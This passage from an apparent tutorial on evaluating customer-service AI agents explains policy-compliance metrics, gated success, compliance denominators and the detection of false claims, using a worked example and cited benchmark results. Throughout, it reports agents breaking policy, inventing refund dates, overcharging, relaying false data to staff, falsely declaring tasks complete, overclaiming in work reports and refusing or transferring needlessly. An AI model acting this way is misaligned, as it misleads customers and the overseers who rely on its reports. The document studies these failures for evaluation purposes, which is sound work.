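The remedies differ in what must be labelled and by whom. Accepted paths, milestones and conditions are specific to each task, so every new task adds work. For ToolSandbox's 1,032 scenarios, one expert wrote the tasks and another played the agent to test the milestones. This took deep knowledge of the tools and many iterations, and Lu and colleagues call the effort an obstacle to enlarging the benchmark. Balaji and colleagues saved time by having a language model draft ten procedure graphs in under an hour, but five contact-centre workers unanimously approved only four of the graphs. Checking verdicts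 afterwards also takes time. Vaghasiya's experts spent 89 hours on their review, or about 11 minutes per task.

Labeling tools takes less work than labeling tasks, because a shop with 15 tools needs only 15 labels however many tasks it tests. Farn and Shin's comparison functions are labels of this kind, as is the distinction between lookups and actions. Kovalenko and Redchych got most of their labels automatically by running each of BFCL's 128 functions in the simulators and comparing the state before and after. They found that 79 functions only read and 49 write. Annotators had to decide only which writes are destructive. The four annotators, two humans and two language models, sometimes disagreed, for example about whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it. Depending on whose labels one uses, Claude Haiku 5.5 made between 70 and 201 unrequested destructive calls in the same 800 conversations.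 The ranking of the models stayed almost the same under every set of labels, so labels of this quality are good enough for choosing between agents, but a count of destructive calls means little without the definition of "destructive" used to produce it.

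## Scoring whether the agent followed the policy

Mei's agent made all the right tool calls, but it issued the return without a clear yes and promised a made-up refund date. A success rate doesn't reliably detect faults like these. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, gpt-4o's success rate fell 22.4 points on airline tasks but only 4.4 on shop tasks.

A small drop can have more than one cause. The weaker gpt-3.5-turbo lost only 1.2 points on the airline tasks (10.8% to 9.6%), where the rules are hard to guess, probably because it couldn't use the rules even with the policy. Deleting the policy also left some rules in place. For example, the description of the shop's exchange tool repeats that the agent must explain the details and ask for explicit confirmation.

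The experiment is easy to run and worth repeating on any new benchmark. If a strong model scores almost as well without the policy, success on that benchmark hardly depends on the policy. But the experiment can't show whether an agent followed a particular rule in a particular conversation. An evaluator has to check the rules one by one to determine that.

### Where the evidence for a rule lies

How hard a rule is to check depends on where a violation would show up. These examples come from τ-bench's two policies.

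| Where to look | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's code | A delivered order allows only one exchange | The tool rejects a second call, so count attempts |
| The log of tool calls | The agent must identify the customer before looking up orders for them | A program compares the order of the calls |
| The messages | The agent must list the details of a return and get an explicit yes | A person or an LLM judge compares messages with calls |
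| Nowhere, until people agree on the meaning | The agent must not give subjective recommendations | Raters settle what counts, then read the messages |

The exchange tool returns an error unless the order's status is "delivered", and a successful exchange changes that status, so an agent can try to break the rule but can't succeed. Evaluators need to decide before scoring whether a failed attempt counts as a violation, because that choice can change the result completely.

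In the shop, the agent may help only one customer per conversation. A program can check this from the logs by comparing the owner of every profile and order the agent opened with the customer it identified. This would catch an agent that identified one customer called Davis but opened the profile of another customer with the same name.

Many rules need more than one kind of evidence. The airline allows any cancellation within 24 hours of booking. After that, unless the airline itself cancelled the flight, an economy passenger needs travel insurance and a reason that the insurance covers, which means health or weather. According to the policy, the tool does not check any of this. The passenger's reason is only in the conversation, but the booking time, cabin and insurance are in the reservation. Splitting such a rule into parts lets a program check the reservation details and leaves less for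 a judge to decide.

### Comparing what the agent read, did and said

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) proposes Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a method for the rules that depend on messages as well as calls. It divides everything an agent does into reads, which retrieve information; writes, which change data; and messages to the user. The evaluator then compares these with each other, with the tool results and with the policy.

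Let $R_t$, $W_t$ and $C_t$ be the agent's reads, writes and messages at step $t$, $P$ the policy, and $O_{\le t}$ everything the tools have returned so far. The four consistency checks are

$$
\begin{aligned}
I_{pc} &= \mathbb{1}[\,\forall t:\ (R_t,W_t,C_t)\ \text{satisfies}\ P\,] && \text{policy compliance}\\
I_{pf} &= \mathbb{1}[\,\forall t:\ \text{policy claims in } C_t \subseteq P\,] && \text{policy faithfulness}\\
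I_{ec} &= \mathbb{1}[\,\forall t:\ \text{action claims in } C_t \leftrightarrow (R_t,W_t)\,] && \text{execution consistency}\\
I_{df} &= \mathbb{1}[\,\forall t:\ \text{data in } C_t \subseteq O_{\le t}\,] && \text{data faithfulness}
\end{aligned}
$$

Each is 1 if the condition holds at every step of the conversation and 0 otherwise.

An agent that changes a passenger's destination when the airline forbids it fails policy compliance. An agent that tells a passenger they have 48 hours to cancel for free, when the policy allows 24, fails policy faithfulness, even if it never cancels anything. An agent fails execution consistency if it claims an action it didn't take or takes one it doesn't mention. It fails data faithfulness if it misstates facts from the tools, such as by giving 5 p.m. as the departure time of a flight that leaves at 11 p.m.

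Applying the formulas takes judgment. A literal subset test would reject Mei's saving of 41.64, because the agent calculated it from the prices and it appears in no tool result. Cao and colleagues therefore gave the semantic checks to an LLM judge, GPT-5, which read the policy, the task's reference solution and the whole transcript. They told it to separate what the agent did (policy compliance) from what it said about the rules (policy faithfulness), so that one false statement would not automatically fail both checks.

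Gated success combines the four checks with the benchmark's own success flag $U$ and two further checks: whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes ($I_{intent}$) and whether it answered every direct question or explained why not ($I_{qf}$):

$$U' = U\cdot I_{pc}\cdot I_{pf}\cdot I_{ec}\cdot I_{df}\cdot I_{intent}\cdot I_{qf}$$

A corrupt success is a conversation with $U=1$ and $U'=0$.

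Mei's agent passes execution consistency, because it reported the return it had made, and data faithfulness, because both amounts were right. It also respected her wishes and answered her question. The three-day refund fails policy faithfulness because the shop's policy gives refund times for cancelled orders and changed payment methods (5 to 7 business days unless the money goes to a gift card) but none for returns. Gated success is therefore 0, whether or not the missing confirmation also counts as a failure.

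### How many successes were corrupt

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four attempts per task and GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. Newer models have since replaced all three.

| Agent and domain | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
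| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on plain success but fell well behind it on gated success, because it broke rules or misinformed customers in about three quarters of its successes.

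GPT-5 had at least one clean success in four attempts on 87% of the retail tasks, but all four attempts were clean on only 24%. So it often violated the policy on tasks it could handle properly. Mistral-Large-3 had a clean success on only 36% of the retail tasks, which looks more like a lack of ability.

The models also failed in different ways on the airline tasks. GPT-5's largest category was policy compliance (35% of its violations), which included compensation the policy doesn't allow and needless transfers to human staff. Nearly half of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations were false or incomplete statements about the rules. Mistral-Large-3 often invented data or got sums wrong. In one of its conversations, a passenger agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, and the agent charged his gift card $209. The final database still matched the reference, because the reference included the upgrade but not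 the agreed price.

A GPT-5 conversation shows why the agent's messages to human colleagues also need checking. A customer insisted she was a Gold member, although the agent had looked up her profile and found a regular membership. When the agent transferred her to a human colleague, it described her as a Gold member in its summary and asked for an exception. The database was unchanged, so the flag was 1, but the colleague now had false information that appeared to come from the airline's system.

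### Reading 131 conversations by hand

Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline conversations that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 124. The judge's mistakes included treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different things. This is good evidence that most flagged conversations had a real fault. But they read only flagged conversations, so they couldn't tell how many violations the judge missed, and the true share of corrupt successes could be higher.

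While reading, they also found faults in the benchmark. In one task, a passenger with a family emergency wants to cancel a basic economy ticket, which the policy doesn't allow. GPT-5 refused to cancel the ticket, change its date or add insurance after booking. It then offered a new booking for 186 dollars, and the passenger accepted. The agent never made the booking because the simulated user's acceptance message also contained the marker that ends the conversation.

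The flag was 1 only because of this accident. The task's written assertions forbid cancelling or changing the old reservation, and a new booking would have satisfied both. But the database check required the database to stay unchanged, so it would have scored the completed booking 0. The people who wrote the task hadn't considered that an agent might refuse all the passenger's requests and then sell her something she was allowed to buy.

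The same problem affects the count of execution failures. Cao and colleagues blame the simulator in GPT-5's case, but in their case notes they fault Mistral-Large-3 for promising and not acting in two conversations that ended the same way, with no turn left for the agent to act. Both conversations contain other serious violations, so they are still corrupt successes, but they are weak evidence that Mistral-Large-3 fails to do what it promises.

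Even a careful reader can misapply a plainly written rule. On the emergency task, GPT-5 and Mistral-Large-3 both told the passenger that she couldn't add insurance after booking. The notes count this as a correct refusal by GPT-5 but as an invented restriction by Mistral-Large-3. τ-bench's airline policy does forbid users from adding insurance after the initial booking. The verdict on Mistral-Large-3's conversation was still right because it had also invented a flight, but the notes listed one violation too many.

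Cao and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of gated success. First, the gate doesn't account for severity. The score falls to 0 whether the agent charges 209 dollars instead of 69 or fails to mention that a passenger could pay for a better cabin when telling her that basic economy tickets can't be modified. They suggest weighting violations by risk, which would require someone to decide how much worse a wrong charge is than an incomplete explanation. Second, the method covers only written rules, so an agent can pass even if it does something that an experienced employee would know not to do but no written rule prohibits. If there is no policy, the two policy checks are left out unless the agent's instructions can serve as one.

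### Completion under Policy

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, had already used a similar gate for agents that operate websites. Their 375 tasks cover a code-hosting service, a shop's back office and a customer database, and carry 3,057 rule checks in total. One rule may require the agent to ask before deleting a record, and another may put certain pages off limits. If $C_t$ is 1 when the agent completes task $t$ and $V_t^d$ counts its violations in category $d$, then

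$$\text{CuP}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\cdot\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_d V_t^d=0\Big]$$

CuP (Completion under Policy) has the same structure as gated success but uses different evidence. Levy and colleagues attach specific rules to each task and write a check for each rule, whereas Cao's judge compares the whole conversation with the whole policy. Checking attached rules makes the verdict easier to reproduce, but it misses violations of any rule that wasn't attached to the task.

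The three web agents tested, all now outdated, completed 24.3% of tasks on average but 15.0% without violating a policy (completion under policy, or CuP), so about 38% of completed tasks involved a violation. CuP was 18.2% on tasks with one active rule and 7.1% on tasks with five or more.

The decline alone doesn't show that agents follow each rule less reliably when there are more of them. An agent that completed 23% of all tasks and kept each rule 79% of the time, however many rules there were, would score about 18% with one rule and 7% with five. To test whether additional rules make agents less reliable, an evaluator would have to measure how often they keep the same rule on the same tasks as other rules are added.

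### Why an idle agent looks compliant

A tempting alternative to the gate is to report compliance as a separate percentage. Levy and colleagues do this with their Risk Ratio, which divides the violations in a category by the number of rules in that category:

$$\text{RiskRatio}_d=\frac{\sum_t V_t^d}{\text{number of rules in category } d}$$

The denominator includes rules the agent never came close to breaking. For example, an agent that can't find the customer's record can't delete it without asking, but it still gets credit for following the rule.

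In *HarmonyGuard*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a guard system for web agents and first measured an unguarded agent on three rule categories of ST-WebAgentBench. Its compliance rate was between 88% and 96%, but its Completion under Policy was only between 3% and 7%. Someone who saw only the compliance rate might think the agent was nearly ready for use.

The same gap appears in customer service with much newer models. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including retail, travel and payments. Every task has a list of checks, and the agent succeeds only if it passes all of them. On 165 tasks, the list includes at least one prohibition: a tool the agent must not call, an argument it must not use, or a record it must leave alone. Across all systems, 91.2% of the attempts at these tasks broke no prohibition, but only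 66.8% passed every check. Nearly three quarters of the failed attempts broke no prohibition and failed only on other checks.

Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest compliance rate, 95.2%, but ranked 14th of 16 in overall success. It also made the fewest tool calls, 2.09 per task, while the system that made the most, 7.68 per task, tied for the lowest compliance. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranked first overall, had a compliance rate of 92.1%. It complied on only five fewer tasks than Nemotron Super, and each task was attempted once, so the difference is too small to conclude that either system follows policy more reliably. The gap in overall success was larger, with Gemini passing every check on 120 of the same 165 tasks and Nemotron Super on 98.

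Banerjee and colleagues point out that a forbidden call can be absent because the model declined to make it, wasn't doing much of anything, or didn't have the tool. Their test agent uses a router, which gives the model only one group of tools at each turn. For the 136 tasks that prohibit a tool or an argument, they reconstructed which tools the model had. A restricted tool was available on at least one turn in only 57.4% of the attempts, so in the rest the model could not have broken the rule.

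A better denominator counts only the cases where the rule applied:

$$\text{compliance with rule } r=\frac{\text{cases where } r \text{ applied and the agent kept it}}{\text{cases where } r \text{ applied}}$$

For the shop's confirmation rule, a case is any call that changes an order. Mei's conversation contains one. An agent that never changes an order has no cases, so it gets no score, whereas the usual method would give it 100%. The number of cases should be reported next to the percentage, because agents that do more have more cases, and two confirmed returns out of two are much weaker evidence than 97 out of 100.

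Other rules apply because of what the customer asks for. If a passenger demands a cancellation that the airline forbids, the rule applies whether or not the agent does anything, and an agent that sends empty replies still complies. For these rules, the better denominator isn't enough, and the evaluator also needs positive evidence that the agent refused, as with τ-bench's impossible tasks.

Compliance scores depend heavily on the choice of cases, as one CRM-Agent-Bench task shows. A customer explicitly asks to reschedule someone else's appointment, which is prohibited, and says that she has permission. When she first asked, all 16 systems had access to the tool that removes an appointment from the schedule. Thirteen tried to use it, ten immediately and three after she pressed them, but the tool rejected every call because the appointment wasn't hers. Only three of the 16 systems never attempted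 the prohibited change, although average compliance on the benchmark was above 90%.

All 16 systems pass this task if the evaluator counts only damage to the data, but 13 fail if attempts count too, as they do in Banerjee and colleagues' scoring. Twelve of those 13 also gave the customer a reply that the LLM judge accepted. Counting attempts is more useful for comparing models, because another company's tool may not check who owns the appointment. Actual damage is more relevant when estimating harm in a system that does check.

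A single task can't give a general rate, and a rate for the whole benchmark would need labels on every turn where a rule applied. This labeling is the main drawback of the better denominator. It takes the least work for rules that apply to particular tool calls, since a program can find those calls in the log.

### Rules that no task tests

Even a good denominator is of no use if it is zero. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) measure how much of a policy a benchmark tests. (Their paper is also called *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, but it is separate from the one by Vaghasiya and colleagues.) They divide the policy into $N$ rules, $p_1,\dots,p_N$, and ask an LLM judge which rules the customer's behaviour in each task would violate. If a customer asks to remove a passenger from a booking, for example, and the policy forbids changing the number of passengers, the task tests that rule. With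 $T(p_k)$ as the set of tasks that test rule $p_k$,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\{k:\ |T(p_k)|\ge K\}\Big|$$

They set $K$ to 3, so a rule counts as covered only if at least three tasks put it under pressure.

On the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, coverage was 0.31 with Claude-4.5-Sonnet as the judge and 0.46 with GPT-5.4. With either judge, at least half of the rules therefore went largely untested. Claude-4.5-Sonnet found an average of 0.38 violations per task and GPT-5.4 found 0.60, or about 19 and 30 in the whole set. Nineteen violations could cover at most six rules. Synthetic benchmarks that strong models generated from the policy contained 1.5 to 2.3 violations per task.

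Counting violations is more informative than counting relevant rules because almost every task involves most of the policy in some way, so the share of rules counted as relevant would be close to 100% for nearly any benchmark. But an agent can follow a rule for months simply because no customer asks it to do otherwise. A high compliance rate on τ³-bench's airline tasks is therefore no evidence about the rules that no task gives the agent a reason to break.

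The measure is rough, as the gap between the two judges' results suggests. It also leaves out much of what went wrong in the conversations above. Koren and colleagues tell the judge to ignore most rules about the agent's own conduct, such as getting confirmation, unless the customer's behaviour violates them or the customer asks the agent to break them. Mei doesn't ask the agent to skip confirmation, so her task wouldn't count as a test of that rule. It does test the rule, though, because her hurry gives the agent a reason to break it. For rules about the agent's conduct, an evaluator can count how many tasks require the action that triggers the rule, and how many of those give the agent some reason to break it.

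### Whether "then return the bottle" means yes

Before a return, the shop's policy requires the agent to "list the action detail and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)". The customer also needs to confirm the order, the items and the payment method for the refund. Mei had given the order number, learned that she would get 54.04 back on her card for the bottle, and written "then return the bottle".

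Two readers could reasonably disagree about whether she confirmed. One could say she did, because she knew the item and the amount, chose the return over the exchange, and gave an instruction. The other could say she didn't, because the agent never put the details together in one message and asked, she never said yes to anything, and "her card" doesn't identify a card. They agree on what happened but disagree about what the rule requires, so rereading the transcript won't help.

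Before scoring with such a rule, it is worth having two people label the same small set of conversations independently. Where they disagree, they should find out which words they read differently and rewrite those. For the confirmation rule, the result might look like this:

> Before each call that changes an order, the agent sends one message stating the action, the order number, the items, the amount, and the type and last four digits of the card or gift card. The customer must accept this in their next message, in any words. Earlier requests do not count as acceptance. If any detail changes, the agent asks again in a new message.

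If adapted to bookings, the last sentence would also settle several of Cao's airline cases. Twice, Kimi-K2-Thinking got a passenger's consent to put a refund on a travel certificate, found that the tool rejected certificates, and used a gift card without asking again. Another case is the passenger who agreed to 69 dollars and paid 209.

Some invented variants of Mei's conversation show what the new wording changes.

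| What happens before the return | Original rule | Reworded rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lists all details, Mei writes "yes" | Kept | Kept |
| The agent lists all details, Mei writes "ok, do it" | Disputed, because she doesn't say "yes" | Kept |
| The agent lists nothing, Mei writes "then return the bottle" | Disputed | Broken |
| The agent lists all details, Mei writes "yes, but to my gift card", and the agent refunds the gift card | Disputed | Broken |

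The last row may seem harsh, since the agent did exactly what Mei asked. A shop that dislikes this result can write the rule so that a customer's own correction counts as confirmation. Raters can apply either version consistently, as long as the rule doesn't leave the choice to them.

Rewording won't remove every disagreement. In CRM-Agent-Bench, pairs of people judging whether agents' replies met short, specific criteria disagreed in 15 of 135 cases. Policies written for human employees, who can ask a manager what a rule means, will usually start out less precise than those criteria.

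The reworded rule is stricter than the original and requires an extra message from customers like Mei, who want to be brief. The evaluator shouldn't decide alone whether the added safety is worth the extra message; that decision belongs to the shop. If the shop accepts the new rule, the agent's policy must include it before anyone scores the agent again. Otherwise the agent will fail for breaking a rule it was never given.

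## Scoring whether the agent's claims to the user are true

Even with the reworded confirmation rule, the agent could promise Mei her money within three days. The shop's database would look the same whether or not the agent made this promise, because it records the return, the item and the payment method but not what the agent said about them. Mei sees only the messages, so what she believes about her refund depends entirely on what the agent tells her.

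An agent can score well on the final state of the database and badly on what it tells the user. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 phone agents and scored the final database separately from faithfulness, which covers faults such as misreported tool results and invented policy details. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the best database score (0.74) but scored only 0.36 for faithfulness, while a system built on GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 on the database and 0.75 for faithfulness. A company that looked only at the database would have ranked the less faithful of these two agents higher. Faithfulness also covers actions that break the policy, so false statements may not explain the whole difference.

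### What a string check can miss

τ-bench does look at the agent's messages, but only for required strings, so an agent that swaps Mei's two amounts still passes. Yao and colleagues count a string as present even inside a longer one, so an agent also passes if it tells her the exchange would save 141.64, which contains "41.64". An agent that writes "54 dollars and 4 cents" is right but fails.

Longer strings don't solve the problem. Requiring "the return would refund 54.04" would catch the swapped amounts, but it would also reject almost every correct sentence. The check works best for something like a tracking number, which has one usual spelling and is hard to produce by accident. It works badly for comparisons, dates and yes-or-no answers. Adding a list of forbidden strings wouldn't reliably catch inventions like the three-day deadline, because nobody can predict everything an agent might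 make up. Barres and colleagues kept the string check unchanged in τ²-bench.

### Failed conversations that end with "all set"

A false claim is especially harmful at the end of a conversation. If a refund failed but the agent tells the customer it went through, she has no reason to call back. Researchers call this a false success: the agent fails a task but tells the user that it is done.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false successes in 9,876 τ²-bench trajectories from the public leaderboard. They came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The success flag was 0 in 1,730 of the trajectories.

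Advani sorted these failures by matching the agent's closing message against two lists of text patterns. The first contains phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The second contains phrases that admit failure, hand the customer over or ask for permission, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". A failure counts as a false success if the message matches only the first list and as an honest failure if it matches only the second. If the message matches both or neither, the failure counts as ambiguous.

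| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

False successes made up 616 of the failures, or 36%, and about 6% of all conversations. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason in writing that an action must have worked instead of checking. Both percentages are worth reporting, because an agent that rarely fails can have a high share of false successes among its failures and still mislead few customers.

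Advani compared the patterns with human labels on 200 failures, half from each of the two main classes. The patterns and labels agreed in 91.5% of cases, and Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. The patterns are therefore good at identifying how a conversation ended, but they don't show whether the closing claim was false. Advani infers falsity from the flag, which can be 0 for a reason unrelated to the claim.

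Suppose Mei's agent returns the bottle correctly, mentions only the 54.04 and closes with "Your return has been submitted". The missing string makes the flag 0, and "has been" is on the first list. The conversation therefore counts as a false success, although the closing sentence is true. Some of the 616 cases are probably like this. The count also leaves out false claims made earlier in a conversation and all false claims in successful conversations, including the three-day deadline.

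Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps, such as email and payments. The agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so the label doesn't depend on wording. The agent wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed trajectories with such a report.

This figure comes from older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), and Advani kept only the two agent designs that ever reported failure. He also left out 1,042 trajectories in which agents of those two designs stopped without reporting anything. Counting these as failures without a false claim would lower the share to about 49%, which is still high and shows that false success is not just a product of the text patterns. However, these agents reported outcomes by choosing between two status values, which is different from explaining an outcome to a customer.

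### Why telecom is different

Advani suggests that telecom has so few false successes because the simulated customer can check whether the phone works. He calls this a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. The telecom tasks differ from the others in several ways that could also reduce false successes.

One possible reason for the difference is that the text patterns suit refunds and bookings better than phone repairs. "Your mobile data is working again" matches neither list, so a false claim in those words would count as ambiguous. This can't explain the whole difference, because the share would be only 21% even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success.

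The scoring may matter more. A telecom task fails when the phone or the line ends up in the wrong state, which the customer can often notice. A retail task can fail because of one wrong argument or a missing string, and the agent may still truthfully report the return it made. Such cases raise the retail share even though the agent said nothing false.

The customer's tools may also change which false claims get counted. If an agent says the phone works and the customer sees no signal, she will object and the conversation will continue, so the false claim will no longer be in the closing message. The customer is better off, but the agent may be no more truthful than it was in retail.

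A fairer test would be to rerun the same retail tasks with and without a tool that lets customers view their own orders, and check every message for false claims. If the agents made fewer false claims when customers had the tool, that would support Advani's explanation.

### Judges against word counts

Advani also tested whether an LLM judge can tell false successes from real ones. He measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

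Five judge models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, judged from conversations whether the agent had completed the task. Advani tried several prompts, such as a checklist, a turn-by-turn review and a version without the agent's closing message. The highest score was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. The same model scored 0.58 with the message included, and showing it the expected actions didn't help (0.63). The judges also rated honest failures as more clearly failed than false successes, although the agent had failed in both cases, apparently because confident wording influenced their ratings.

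A much simpler program did better. It counts words and word pairs, gives less weight to those that occur in many conversations, and learns from labelled examples which ones suggest a false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data.

Advani makes a stronger claim for practical use: if each method flags 10% of conversations for human review, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The share of false successes that a method finds is

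$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{flag rate}\times\text{precision}}{\text{share of false successes in the sample}}$$

where precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are false successes. The classifier's precision was 50%, which implies a sample with about 7% false successes. The judge's was 58%, which implies about 45%. In a sample like that, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of the conversations. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so the classifier's lead of 0.83 to 0.64 is better evidence.

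The AppWorld detection results are also weaker than they look. The classifier scored 0.95 and the judges at most 0.54, but every trajectory in this test had failed. The classifier only had to distinguish agents that wrote "success" from agents that wrote "fail", which is already visible in the log. A perfect judge would mark every task incomplete and score 0.5.

The τ²-bench classifier has three weak points of its own.

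The classifier's false-success labels depend on wording. A conversation could be labelled a false success only if its closing message contained a completion phrase, while real successes could end in any way, including a correct refusal. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise completion phrases, and "has been" and "successfully" are among its strongest signals. When Advani removed the 30 strongest signals, AUROC fell by only 0.001. But that test used the same tasks for training and testing, so the classifier could also learn which tasks usually fail. On unseen tasks, the full classifier's AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.83. Repeating the removal test on unseen tasks would make it more convincing.

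**The classifier's performance depends on the domain.** When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, depending on the version, which is hardly better than the best judge. With 100 labelled examples per class from the new domain, the simplest version recovered to 0.83, so anyone using it in a new domain would have to label some conversations first.

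The classifier can miss false successes when agents change how they word their closing messages. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success. This made every conversation a false success, but the classifier's verdict changed to "false success" in only ten. A new model with a different closing style could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

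The classifier takes little enough compute to run on every conversation, and it can help choose which ones people should read first. A customer or a shop can't use it to find out which sentence was false.

### Checking one claim at a time

Advani's judges had to decide whether a task was complete, which is a broader question than whether the agent's statements match the record. Judges have done better on the narrower question. In *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), judges rated how far agents' final reports overstated what the agents had done, with AUROC between 0.72 and 0.84. This test may have been easier, since judges that saw only the report and the files still reached 0.76 to 0.80.

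Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, provide a more direct comparison. They gave GPT-6 Astra 409 reports by coding agents, together with the records of the work. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of the false or unsupported ones. When it had to identify each claim and compare it with the records, guided by a list of common faults, it found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. Coding reports are not customer conversations, but the method carries over easily:

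1. Split each agent message into single statements that could be true or false. Skip greetings, questions and sympathy, but keep implied claims such as "all done".
2. Decide whether each statement is about data (a price, a date, a status), an action (something the agent did or will do) or a rule (what the policy allows or promises).
3. Look for the evidence. A data claim needs a tool result that the agent already had, or simple arithmetic on one. A claim about a completed action needs an earlier successful tool call with matching arguments, and a promised action needs a later one. A rule claim needs a passage in the policy.
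4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
5. Count a repeated false claim once, at the turn where it first appears. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) does this by marking later repeats as propagation.

The order of events matters when scoring claims about actions. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) compared what phone agents for a fictional bank said with their tool logs. They found at least 27 mismatches: 14 claims with no supporting tool evidence, four that contradicted a tool result, and nine that were premature or misstated the existing situation. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending card replacement and ordered a new one, but the log contained only the order. Only seven mismatches came from a test criterion that directly required a truthful account. The judge happened to mention the other 20 while explaining different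 failures, so the real number may be much higher.

Programs can check some claims against the record. *AgentLTL* (2026) includes a rule that everything named in the final answer, such as an order number, must appear in an earlier tool result. The rule catches an invented order number but not a real one given for the wrong order. A person or an LLM judge still has to check claims in free wording.

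### Mei's conversation, claim by claim

Mei's agent made six checkable claims.

| Turn | Claim | Kind | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | She can have one return or one exchange | Rule | The policy on delivered orders | Supported |
| 4 | The return would refund 54.04 | Data | The bottle's price in call 2 | Supported |
| 4 | The exchange would save 41.64 | Data | Price differences from calls 2, 3 and 4 | Supported |
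| 4 | The refund will go to her card | Action | The payment method in call 6 | Supported |
| 4 | It will arrive within three days | Rule | None in the policy or any tool result | Unsupported |
| 6 | The return has been submitted | Action | Call 6 | Supported |

Five of the six claims are supported, or 83%. The percentage alone is a poor score, because an agent can raise it by adding true but pointless statements. The report should also give the number of unsupported and contradicted claims, and preferably list them, since a false delivery date and a false product colour do different amounts of harm. Exact wording matters too, because the tool only sets the order's status to "return requested", which would not have supported the claim "your refund has been processed".

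Three invented variants show how the methods differ. In each, the agent leaves out the deadline and closes with "Your return has been submitted".

| Variant | Success flag | Closing-message label | Claim check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It swaps the two amounts, and Mei still returns the bottle | 1 | None, because the flag is 1 | Two claims contradicted |
| It writes "54 dollars and 4 cents" | 0 | False success | All claims supported |
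| It gives both amounts but never issues the return | 0 | False success | Claims about the return unsupported |

The second and third variants get the same label, although only the agent in the third misinforms Mei.

### When the evidence itself misleads

A claim can match a tool result and still be wrong. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), an account tool that reports only overdue bills returns zero, and agents repeat that figure to the caller instead of calling the payment-arrangements tool. To catch this error, the evaluator has to know what the account tool measures. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compares clear and misleading wordings of the same tool results and finds that the misleading ones cause errors by both the agents and the models that check them. It is therefore worth checking the tools' output for ambiguous wording before blaming the agent.

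The check can also be too strict. In one of Yang's cases, an agent correctly reported that an installation command had created a file. The detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it. A shop's check would be similarly strict if it required the agent to look up an order again after the return tool had confirmed the new status. The instructions for step 3 should specify which effects of a successful call count as evidence.

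Checking claims also misses what the agent leaves out. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents to review sets of files and checked which files they had opened. Of the reviews that skipped at least one file, 53% falsely claimed to be complete, 20% admitted the gap, and 27% didn't mention it, so checking only the agents' statements would have missed those 27%.

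For customer service, the evaluator can list everything the customer asked for and mark each item as done, openly declined or ignored without comment. If Mei's agent gives her only the 54.04, every claim it makes may be true, but it hasn't answered her question about the exchange, so she has to choose without knowing what the other option would save her.

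## Scoring the quality of the conversation

An agent can return Mei's bottle, keep every rule and tell her nothing false, yet still be tiresome to deal with. It might ask for her order number twice or bury the two amounts in a long paragraph. A program can measure how many messages the customer has to write, how long the agent's replies are and how often it repeats a question. A person or an LLM judge has to assess other qualities, including whether a reply is relevant and clear, whether the tone fits, how the agent handles a correction, and whether it respects the customer's stated preferences.

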